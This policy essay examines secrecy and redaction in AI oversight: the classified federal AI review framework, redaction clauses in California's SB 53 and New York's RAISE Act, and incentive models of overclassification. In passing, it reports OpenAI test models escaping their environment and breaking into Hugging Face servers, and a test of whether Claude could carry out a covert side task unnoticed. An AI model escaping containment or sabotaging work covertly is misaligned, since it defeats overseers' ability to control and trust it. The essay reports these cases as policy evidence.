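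The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure are both strongest for the list of trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the government justifies withholding the names on the grounds that officials derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office. Customer lists are a common example of the business information that Exemption 4 protects. But the government decides which partners to approve, and approval is valuable because a company with early access can find the flaws in its own software before others do. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

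The dates in the index add to the case for disclosure. The earliest message to a lab is from 25 June, more than five weeks before the finished framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had completed the rules for choosing them. Much of the security argument also lapses once a model is on general sale, because a hacker then gains little by knowing who had it a month earlier. The Public Interest Declassification Board's 2012 idea of short-term secrets would suit the lists of partners, because officials could set each one to become public when the model does, without a review. The developers' commercial objection would remain, but the government could publish its selection criteria and the number of partners without naming any customer.

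The order already lists the subjects that the terms cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The government publishes its standard contract clauses on similar matters, and a contractor can follow them without revealing how it guards a particular building. The same division between public terms and private security details would work here. Publishing the terms would also address a concern among some smaller labs, which can't meet security requirements they haven't seen. Fortune (2026) reported that these labs worry customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved".

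The government identified only one record on legal authority, the draft executive order dated nine days before the President signed the final one. According to the index, it includes discussion of authorities between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Legal privilege may well protect that discussion, but advice about a draft is different from the legal basis the government finally adopted. It is strange that the search found no later record of legal authority for programmes that began in July and August.

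The government may not need a special statute to invite companies to cooperate. If that is its position, it could say so in a sentence without revealing any advice. The signed order cites only the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Protect Democracy makes a stronger point about compulsion. The June directive to Anthropic used an export-control power that, according to the group's complaint, the government had never before used to control access to an AI model. Developers and courts have good reason to know whether officials would use that power against a developer that declined the voluntary review.

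### What other testers have published

Government testers have been more open before. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes had tested both models before release, under voluntary agreements. The reports described the tests and gave results, including scores on publicly available hacking exercises. In 2025 CAISI also published a report comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones.

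These reports show that a government can publish results and methods without revealing its sensitive questions. They are weaker evidence that it can safely publish thresholds, because the models of 2024 were much worse at hacking than those of 2026, so an attacker could learn very little from their scores, and neither institute was deciding who could use a model. Responsibility has also moved. The director of an intelligence agency now decides which models are covered, and the agencies carrying out Executive Order 14409 only have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI.

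Protect Democracy contrasts the unpublished framework with disclosure in the private sector. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reconstruction, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity.

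The comparison favours OpenAI a little too much, because the attack was already public and a company explaining a past failure reveals less than an agency explaining what it is looking for. But the complaint is right that, because of the secrecy, evaluators and companies working on this kind of escape cannot know whether the government's review tests for it, or whether their new safeguards conflict with federal requirements they haven't seen.

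## Company redactions under AI transparency laws

California began requiring AI developers to publish their review rules while the federal government did not publish its own. The state enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law lets a company redact parts of what it publishes and does not require anyone to check whether the redactions are justified.

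### What companies must publish and report

The most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, requires each of them to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards against them and the use of outside testers.

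A large developer that releases a new model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report any critical safety incident to it within 15 days of discovering the incident.

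### The redaction clause

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Before publishing its framework, the developer blacks out the score at which it would delay a release. SB 53 allows this if the redaction is "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer might cite trade secrecy because rivals could learn how it tests, or public safety because the score might help someone choose which model to steal.

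The company must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, but only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. The law doesn't specify whether a two-word label such as "public safety" is enough.

The company must also keep the redacted text for five years. After that, SB 53 no longer stops it from deleting the only full copy. The law has no equivalent of the 25-year rule for classified records, so a redaction never expires, and the public may lose the information for good if nobody acts.

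SB 53 gives no official an express right to see the unredacted text and sets out no procedure for disputing a redaction. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". An unnecessary redaction would arguably break the law, and the Attorney General could probably get the hidden text through an investigation or lawsuit, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem. That person would most likely be an employee who works on safety incidents, since the law protects these employees when they report violations to the Attorney General.

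Federal secrecy can also limit what these documents disclose. A company that learned its model had crossed the National Security Agency's classified threshold would have to leave that out. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and the unpublished federal terms cover nondisclosure, among other subjects.

### Reports the public can't request

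SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. The exemption covers each report as a whole and has no end date. The legislature's reason was that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is convincing for an open security hole, but much less so for one the company fixed years ago.

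From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public might learn that there were six incidents but not which companies had them.

Many serious failures wouldn't count as incidents. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

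### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical in wording to California's, but other parts differ.

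| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Public can request incident reports | No | No |
| State office can add reporting duties | The act gives no such power | Yes |

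New York and California both dropped stronger checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to make unredacted protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amended act has no such duty, although the new state office might restore a similar one through its rules. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's law required yearly independent audits from 2030 and a description of testing procedures "in specific detail". *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, describes the same pattern in several states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

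The European Union relies more on its regulator than California does. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give its AI Office each update to their framework within five business days. The code asks for an unredacted copy, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. The code asks companies to publish only a summarised version, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU officials can therefore compare the full text with the public one. The public may see more in California, but no official there automatically receives the redacted material.

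### Should someone check the redactions?

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) made the main case against unchecked redactions while four states were still considering their bills. Almost anything can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. This could include training data, failed experiments, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. Usually only a court tests a trade secret claim, so companies have good reason to redact anything that might qualify.

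Hattingh's more fundamental worry is about valid secrecy claims. A developer might invent a safety test so simple that a rival could copy it from a one-line description. The developer could then lawfully redact the whole test, leaving outsiders unable to judge whether it was any good.

Hattingh proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to hide information that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks. Companies would also send their redactions to the Attorney General, who could contest them, a check similar to one that chemical makers already face.

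Waiting could make such changes harder. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court gave weight to whether the government had promised to keep the data secret when the company submitted it. Hattingh fears that permissive laws will lead AI companies to expect secrecy too, and that courts will later protect that expectation.

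One reply is that disclosure can be dangerous, because an intruder could use a detailed account of how a company monitors its systems to learn what to avoid. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose more about the models they use internally, but they weigh the risks of disclosing each type of information. Those risks are a good reason to allow redactions, but an official could still check the redactions by reading the full text in private.

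Another reply is that developers benefit from looking open. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic says that it endorsed SB 53 and has had a policy on extreme risks since 2023, before any law required one. The company made a more damaging admission in its August 2026 risk report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, so SB 53 probably didn't require the company to report the failure as an incident.

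That supports the argument about reputation, at least for one company. But The Next Web also reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so reputation alone seems an unreliable check.

### Five redactions in one report

The best-documented redactions are in Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave the unredacted text to the research group METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

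Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. Four footnotes cited "intellectual property protection" and one cited "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four passages labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security. It judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

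These are small faults, and the hidden text had little effect on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were to arguments in the public text, such as Anthropic's use of a small survey of its own employees as its main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

Information that Anthropic left out of even the unredacted report seems to have mattered more than the five redactions. The company answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. The report included results from a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more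 worried about uncaught errors elsewhere in the report.

The example is limited evidence about SB 53. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the policy behind its risk reports as voluntary. It also chose to show METR the full text, which a company with weaker reasons for its redactions might not do.

### Other known redactions

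| Anthropic document | What it withheld | Stated reason | Outside or internal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Some passages | Public rationales | METR: justified on balance |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | Five passages | Intellectual property (4), public safety (1) | METR: defensible, though part of one could be public |
| Risk report, February 2026 | At least one whole appendix, including its title | None in the contents list | None known |
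| Risk report, August 2026 | At least one whole incident | None in The Next Web's account | Claude's review: a less specific version could have run |

METR (2025) made the judgement on the pilot report. The contents list of Anthropic's February report shows the missing appendix as "[Appendix redacted]". For the August report, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether the draft omitted or redacted too much. The resulting review described the missing incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and said "the public record is poorer for its absence".

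The criticism came from Anthropic's own model, which is not an independent auditor, but it is hard to dismiss because Anthropic published it and called it fair. The redaction also seems more serious than those METR examined, because it removed an entire event. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the report but had not done so when the report was published.

All four documents come from Anthropic, which probably reflects its openness more than how much it hides. Readers can count redactions only when a company writes a detailed document and marks what it has removed.

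### Vague text needs no redaction

A company that never writes down a precise threshold has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to justify a redaction or keep an unredacted copy for five years. SB 53 makes it easy to avoid precision, because it requires summaries and an account of how a developer "approaches" each subject. The redaction clause may slightly encourage vague writing, since readers can see a redaction and ask about it.

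Some frameworks have become vaguer. Zhu compared successive versions and found that in 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, changed one of its danger thresholds from AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to acceleration "from historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. In June 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a particular test and replaced it with a general process for deciding whether risks are acceptable.

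Zhu also checked whether companies told readers about such changes. The explanations that came with eight revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the 392 material changes. The figure falls to 30 percent without the changes for which the company named the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. Across all twelve revisions Zhu traced, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

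These figures measure poor explanation rather than secrecy, because anyone can compare two published versions. They also depend heavily on judgement. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Weakened commitments were less likely than strengthened ones to be clearly explained, but the gap nearly disappears under the more lenient measure. In revisions before SB 53 took effect, 60 percent of changes lacked a clear explanation, compared with 67 percent afterwards, but there are too few revisions to tell whether the law made a difference.

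Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework shows how a company can make changes hard to check without redacting anything. By July 2026 it had gone through four versions. The March changelog lists revised risk tiers in all four risk categories but doesn't indicate whether they became stricter or looser. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the company's portal. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework but doesn't expressly require it to keep the old one online.

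Other reviewers have similar complaints. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 gets companies to disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they do it. A separate California law on training data has had comparable results. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that Google responded with one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, although Anthropic gave much more detail.

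### Enforcement

An early test of SB 53 could involve a missing explanation instead of a redaction. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 framework, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no published account of the revision. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" but doesn't define the term. The Attorney General could investigate a missing justification without seeing any redacted text, so it would be a much easier case than a disputed trade secret.

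There is very little evidence on enforcement. Zhu's study, from September 2026, mentions no action under SB 53. The state's yearly reports, which begin in January 2027, must cover safety incidents but don't have to cover redactions. None of the studies above counts redactions across the documents companies published to comply with the law, so we can't tell how common they are or how many are unjustified.

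## Why secrecy labels spread and whether AI oversight shares the causes

A lawyer redacting an AI safety report and a Pentagon analyst stamping a memo Secret follow different rules, but both have to guess what will happen to them if they release something harmful or hide something harmless. For officials in the classification system, the consequences of these two mistakes are very different.

### Unequal penalties

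*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011), a Brennan Center for Justice report, collected evidence on whether officials are punished for overclassifying. A Defense Department committee wrote in 1956 that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for letting sensitive information out, but rarely for over-protecting it. A House subcommittee reached the same conclusion in 1958. A former FBI official called it a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying".

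The formal penalties for overclassification have become harsher. President Nixon's order provided for a reprimand for repeated abuse. President Carter's added suspension, dismissal and loss of classification authority for people who overclassified knowingly and wilfully, and President Obama's extended the penalties to negligence. Yet Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost their job or their classification authority for overclassifying. Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee the same thing twelve years later.

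Agencies can't punish classification mistakes they don't look for. In fiscal year 2005 ISOO visited 18 agencies and found that seven had no self-inspection programme and another seven had programmes that never looked at classified documents. In 2017 almost a quarter of agencies still weren't reviewing documents. The Joint Security Commission proposed in 1994 that every agency appoint an ombudsman to sample its documents and identify who had made the mistakes, but the government never took this up.

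Colleagues rarely object either. Agencies made nearly 77 million classification decisions in fiscal year 2010, and employees formally challenged 722. If only a tenth of those decisions were wrong, there was one challenge for every 10,700 mistakes. Counts of decisions are inflated, so the true ratio is less extreme, but 722 challenges are unlikely to worry officials who overclassify. Challengers may have to complain to the official who made the decision, and they get no reward for being right.

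There is less evidence on the other penalty, punishment for honestly judging that something was safe to release. Goitein and Shapiro don't count how many officials agencies have punished for this, as opposed to leaking. Officials may fear this punishment more than they need to, but the fear would still affect their choices.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose an official has written a memo and isn't sure whether it needs a label. If the official considers only their own interests, they will mark it when

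p × L > q × R + h

- **p** is the chance of blame for a harmful release, and **L** is what that blame would cost the official.
- **q** is the chance of blame for a needless label, and **R** is what that would cost.
- **h** is the effort of marking the memo.

The public's benefit from reading the memo doesn't appear anywhere. Even the harm from releasing it counts only if somebody might blame the official.

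These numbers are invented, and both harm and effort are measured in working days. If the memo goes out unmarked, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of trouble that would do 1,000 days' worth of damage to the official's career, so p × L is 1 day. A needless label has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a reprimand equivalent to 5 days, so q × R is 0.0005 days. Marking the memo takes about five minutes, or 0.01 days. The official marks it because the total for marking is 0.0105 days, compared with 1 day for leaving it unmarked. They would leave it unmarked only if the chance of trouble were below about 1 in 95,000.

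| Change (invented numbers) | p × L | q × R + h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0105 | Marks |
| Appeals double q | 1 | 0.011 | Marks |
| A written reason raises h to 24 minutes | 1 | 0.0505 | Marks |
| An audit raises q to 1 in 25 | 1 | 0.21 | Marks |
| The same audit, with R raised to 30 days | 1 | 1.21 | Leaves unmarked |
| The same audit with R at 5 days, and a safe harbour that cuts L to 100 days | 0.1 | 0.21 | Leaves unmarked |

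Under these assumptions, an audit works only if it has consequences or if officials feel safer leaving information unmarked. Goitein and Shapiro proposed both. Inspectors general would check individual classifiers, and anyone who kept failing would face escalating penalties. People who left information unmarked because their guidance was ambiguous would not be punished. In an op-ed, Goitein suggested that classifiers who did badly be audited again every six months, with consequences rising from retraining to the loss of their authority to classify.

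Goitein and Shapiro also wanted officials to explain each decision on a short electronic form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a response to their report, objected that officials can devise a reason for almost any label. It favored having people with a range of views review the decisions. The objection holds for reasons nobody reads, which only add a few minutes to h. A reason that an auditor reads also raises q, because a weak explanation makes a bad label easier to spot.

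Appeals are better at getting documents released than at improving the original decisions to classify them. Goitein reports that agencies released all or part of the document in about 99 percent of the mandatory declassification reviews they decided in 2021. But such a review can come many years after someone classified the document, and that person normally faces no penalty if the label is overturned.

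Marking can also save effort, because deciding that something is safe takes time. Former Pentagon officials admitted in one study that they classified virtually all their draft policy papers because they were so busy. Classified computer systems make this easier by offering labels from a menu, sometimes with one already selected. Unredacted describes a 1976 CIA study which found that one office routinely added codeword material to its reports so that it could use a fast press upstairs and save a day or so of waiting. When secrecy is the quicker option, people will choose it even if p is zero. Changing the default on the form might then reduce unnecessary marking more than a small penalty would.

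#### What expiry does

Expiry limits how many labels exist at once. Suppose an agency applies 1,000 labels a year. If each label expires after 25 years, the number in force levels off at 25,000. A ten-year limit lowers that to 10,000, and a two-year limit to 2,000. With no limit, the number grows by 1,000 every year.

Renewals weaken the effect of a deadline. If the agency renews half its labels at every ten-year deadline, the total settles at 20,000 instead of 10,000. That rate is plausible, since reviewers in 2017 kept classified nearly half the pages they examined under the 25-year rule. A deadline therefore reduces the total much more if renewing a label takes real work.

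### Habit, rivalry and embarrassment

The inequality assumes that people think about the choice, and often they don't. The CIA study described offices where nobody could find a Confidential stamp and the secretary automatically stamped a paper Secret if the officer forgot to mark it. The government had cut the number of people who could classify from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971, but the study found little evidence of a drop in the amount of classified paper produced.

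Staff can overclassify simply by following a classification guide. One State Department guide instructed them to classify information about certain international disputes if releasing it might "inflame emotions". Someone who follows that instruction will overclassify without being afraid of anything. ISOO's 2017 check, which found only 4 percent of documents overclassified under the existing rules, is further evidence that the guides are a cause. If fear were pushing people far beyond their instructions, inspectors should have found more. But the people who write guides face the same unequal penalties, and others copy their caution into thousands of documents, so fear and habit probably work together.

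Rivalry between agencies gives them a private gain from classifying information. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had reclassified some information at a higher level to keep it from staff at the National Counterterrorism Center. Rodney McDaniel thought only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets and attributed as much as 90 percent to turf protection. That would make turf protection the only cause of overclassification, which is implausible.

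Officials can also benefit from secrecy when it hides something embarrassing. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify papers about experiments on people if the papers might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1950s the government classified photographs of military cargo planes it had converted into plush passenger planes. A congressman who wrote to ask about the planes found his letter had been stamped Secret. The rules forbid classifying information to hide embarrassment, but the ban depends on what the official intended, and an official can nearly always think of some security reason.

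These cases are serious, but they can't explain most overclassification. In 2006 an American diplomat marked as Confidential a description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, including which family holds a reception on which day. The label seems unlikely to have been meant to protect anyone from embarrassment. Fear and habit better explain why there are so many needless secrets, while rivalry and concealment probably account for a smaller number that matter more to oversight. That distinction is important for AI, where there are few labels but some cover whole programmes.

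### Who labels AI information

| Person | What they risk by releasing | What they risk by hiding too much | What they gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government model tester | Prosecution, loss of clearance | Almost nothing | Cooperation from developers, freedom from criticism |
| Regulator's official | Discipline, a dispute with the company | Little, unless the law requires a decision | Less work |
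| Company lawyer | Permanent loss of a trade secret, help for attackers | A possible fine, some distrust | An advantage over rivals, fewer awkward questions |
| Outside auditor | A broken contract, no access next time | A reputation for missing problems | A good relationship with the company |

The government tester most closely resembles the officials in the earlier record. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking, so secrecy is already the default. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. In October, Conner had already described the review as a de facto licensing system. If a tester wrongly blocks a model, the developer is likely to be the only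 outsider who knows, and it needs the same agency's goodwill for its next model.

Officials at a regulator mostly handle labels that someone else applied. EPA staff risked criminal charges for releasing a company's information, and they rarely challenged its confidentiality claims until Congress required them to decide on them within 90 days. California officials have even less to decide, because the law exempts entire incident reports from public records requests. There, h is effectively negative, since only disclosure would take effort.

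Company lawyers have a reason for caution that no government classifier has. Information stops counting as a trade secret if the company doesn't take reasonable precautions to protect it, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Publishing slightly too much can therefore permanently end the legal right.

Suppose a passage is worth $10 million as a secret, and publishing it has a 1 percent chance of destroying that value. The expected loss from publishing is $100,000. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so if a needless redaction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of incurring it, the expected fine is $1,000. The lawyer would redact the passage as long as the chance of that fine was below 1 in 10. All these numbers except the maximum penalty are invented.

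*Private Accountability* also points out the paradox that nobody can know whether source code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it. Likewise, nobody can know whether a redacted test result qualifies without seeing the unredacted version.

An outside auditor has the best reasons to resist needless redactions, because its audits are worth little without a reputation for finding problems. METR publicly criticised some of Anthropic's redactions, but it had seen the full text only by invitation, and an auditor that depends on invitations has to consider whether criticism will jeopardise the next one. A legal right of access would largely remove that worry.

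The biggest developers may also be comfortable with government secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that they have already seen the federal review rules, so they have less reason than their smaller competitors to demand publication.

### Where the comparison weakens

In the 1990s, about three million people could apply classification labels in the United States. Only a few agencies and large developers decide what to hide about frontier AI models, so one small office could read every redaction instead of sampling them. There should also be less mechanical copying of labels. But there are fewer colleagues to notice a bad label, and each label can hide more.

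AI companies also gain from publicity, which adds to the right side of the inequality. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods. An announcement like this warns the public, but it also shows customers and investors how capable the models are.

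A desire for publicity can lead to selective disclosure instead of openness. Goitein and Shapiro give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund El Salvador's government. It released parts of a CIA report in which Salvadoran officers promised to punish human rights offenders, but withheld the conclusion that their government was "incapable of undertaking a real crackdown on the death squads". An AI developer could similarly publish good test results and withhold bad ones.

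Much AI information also ages quickly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study how to protect the techniques that improve AI systems. Their summary for the research institute RAND estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. A technique that gives a company a large lead today may therefore be worth little in three years, and a ten-year secrecy label on it would be mostly wasted.

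These cryptographic weaknesses, by contrast, are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a method of exploiting them stays dangerous until people replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer. A secrecy label on the method should end when most of the important systems have been replaced, whatever the date.

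### The case that AI information needs more protection

Many people who worry about AI think the real danger is too little secrecy. The *lock down the labs* section of *Situational Awareness* criticizes AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" while claiming to build what could be the most powerful weapon America has ever had. It warns that China could steal a model's weights or the main algorithmic breakthroughs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), itself published with redactions, asserts that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them.

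Some recent evidence supports this view. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas reasonably infers that a government's hackers could do at least as well. If a rival steals the leading system, the company that built it also loses the lead it might have used to slow down and make the system safe.

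RAND estimates that stealing algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of work. The theft couldn't be undone, and some of the insights might make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

This case is persuasive about security, but it doesn't justify most public redactions. Blacking out a line in a published report costs a company almost nothing and does nothing to stop a hacker who is already inside its network. Protection against spies is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss measures that affect remote work, travel and communication, some of which might need government support and years of preparation. In the inequality, h is therefore tiny for a label and very large for security. A company can easily hide too much from the public while protecting too little from spies, and the Moynihan Commission found much the same combination in government.

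Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want organisations to weigh each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it, but they don't say which insights deserve protection. Their rule is better than treating everything about a frontier model as sensitive, although it leaves out the public's interest in knowing.

#### Harmless facts in combination

Larry Combest worried that spies could piece together harmless old records. The same worry is the best argument against judging each passage about AI on its own. In 1940, for example, physicists working in the United States withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. According to a history cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could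 never obtain in sufficient quantity. The carbon measurement may have changed the course of their programme.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a developer publishes how long it trained a model, a supplier reveals how many chips it delivered, and a job advertisement mentions an unusual technique. A rival could combine the three to estimate how efficient the training was and guess why. Even news that something is possible can help others, because they learn that the search for it is worth funding. VandeHei reports that the labs haven't broken modern encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, which would interest a foreign codebreaking agency.

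The argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact might combine with another. Agencies have stretched similar reasoning to cover newspapers. Someone who relies on it should at least be able to say what the other facts are, who probably has them, and when they will stop mattering. Outsiders also need to combine facts, for example to notice that several minor failures at different companies have the same cause.

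### Proposals to classify AI research

Some proposals would restrict the research itself. Mark and Scher examine a system modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify types of AI research, including work by private companies and universities. Publishing that research would carry penalties like those for publishing other classified information. They suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped to limit the spread of weapons, but acknowledge that the effect may be indirect. Building a bomb also takes scarce materials and extensive infrastructure. Advanced AI needs scarce chips, but better algorithms reduce the number required, so secrecy about algorithms could matter more than secrecy about physics did.

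The main legal obstacle to classifying research is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, which means the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A working method for breaking common encryption might meet that test, but a paper on how to make training 5 percent cheaper almost certainly wouldn't.

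*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further and prohibit research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Countries could start by restricting publication and funding. Because the aim is to stop the research, the usual complaint that overclassification keeps useful knowledge from people only partly applies. But an agency would still have to decide what falls under the ban, and its officials would have the familiar reasons to include too much.

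The United States may be about to try a narrower version. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and make the companies show it any significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work at its request. It is unclear whether the rules would be formal or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when".

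Temporary secrecy about methods seems justified here, because attackers could use them before defenders had time to respond. Letting the NSA decide alone is much harder to defend. It protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Its public warning in December, which came sooner than even the companies expected, counts against the suspicion that it would do so. Still, a body without a codebreaking mission should have a say in how long such secrets last.

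Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* disputes the assumption that AI must become a national security matter. This is relevant to secrecy labels because once an agency treats a subject as a security matter, releasing information about it becomes riskier for every official involved. That raises p and L even if the information hasn't changed.

### Predictions

If unequal penalties and permanent defaults cause excess secrecy in AI as they did in government, the following should happen:

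1. **The federal framework.** By the end of 2027, the government will have released at least one full paragraph of the seven-page review framework that it withheld completely in October 2026. If every paragraph is still secret on 1 January 2028, this prediction is wrong.
2. **Company claims.** If a US state gives an official the unredacted text of AI safety documents and a duty to rule on the redactions, the official will reject at least 20 percent of the first 100, wholly or partly. EPA's figure was 9 percent in its earliest decisions and about 40 percent later, so this could easily fail.
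3. **Old redactions.** By the end of 2028, large AI developers will have restored fewer than one in ten of the passages they visibly redacted from safety documents published in 2026, even though newer models will have replaced the ones described. A higher share would suggest that the benefits of publicity are stronger than the inequality implies.
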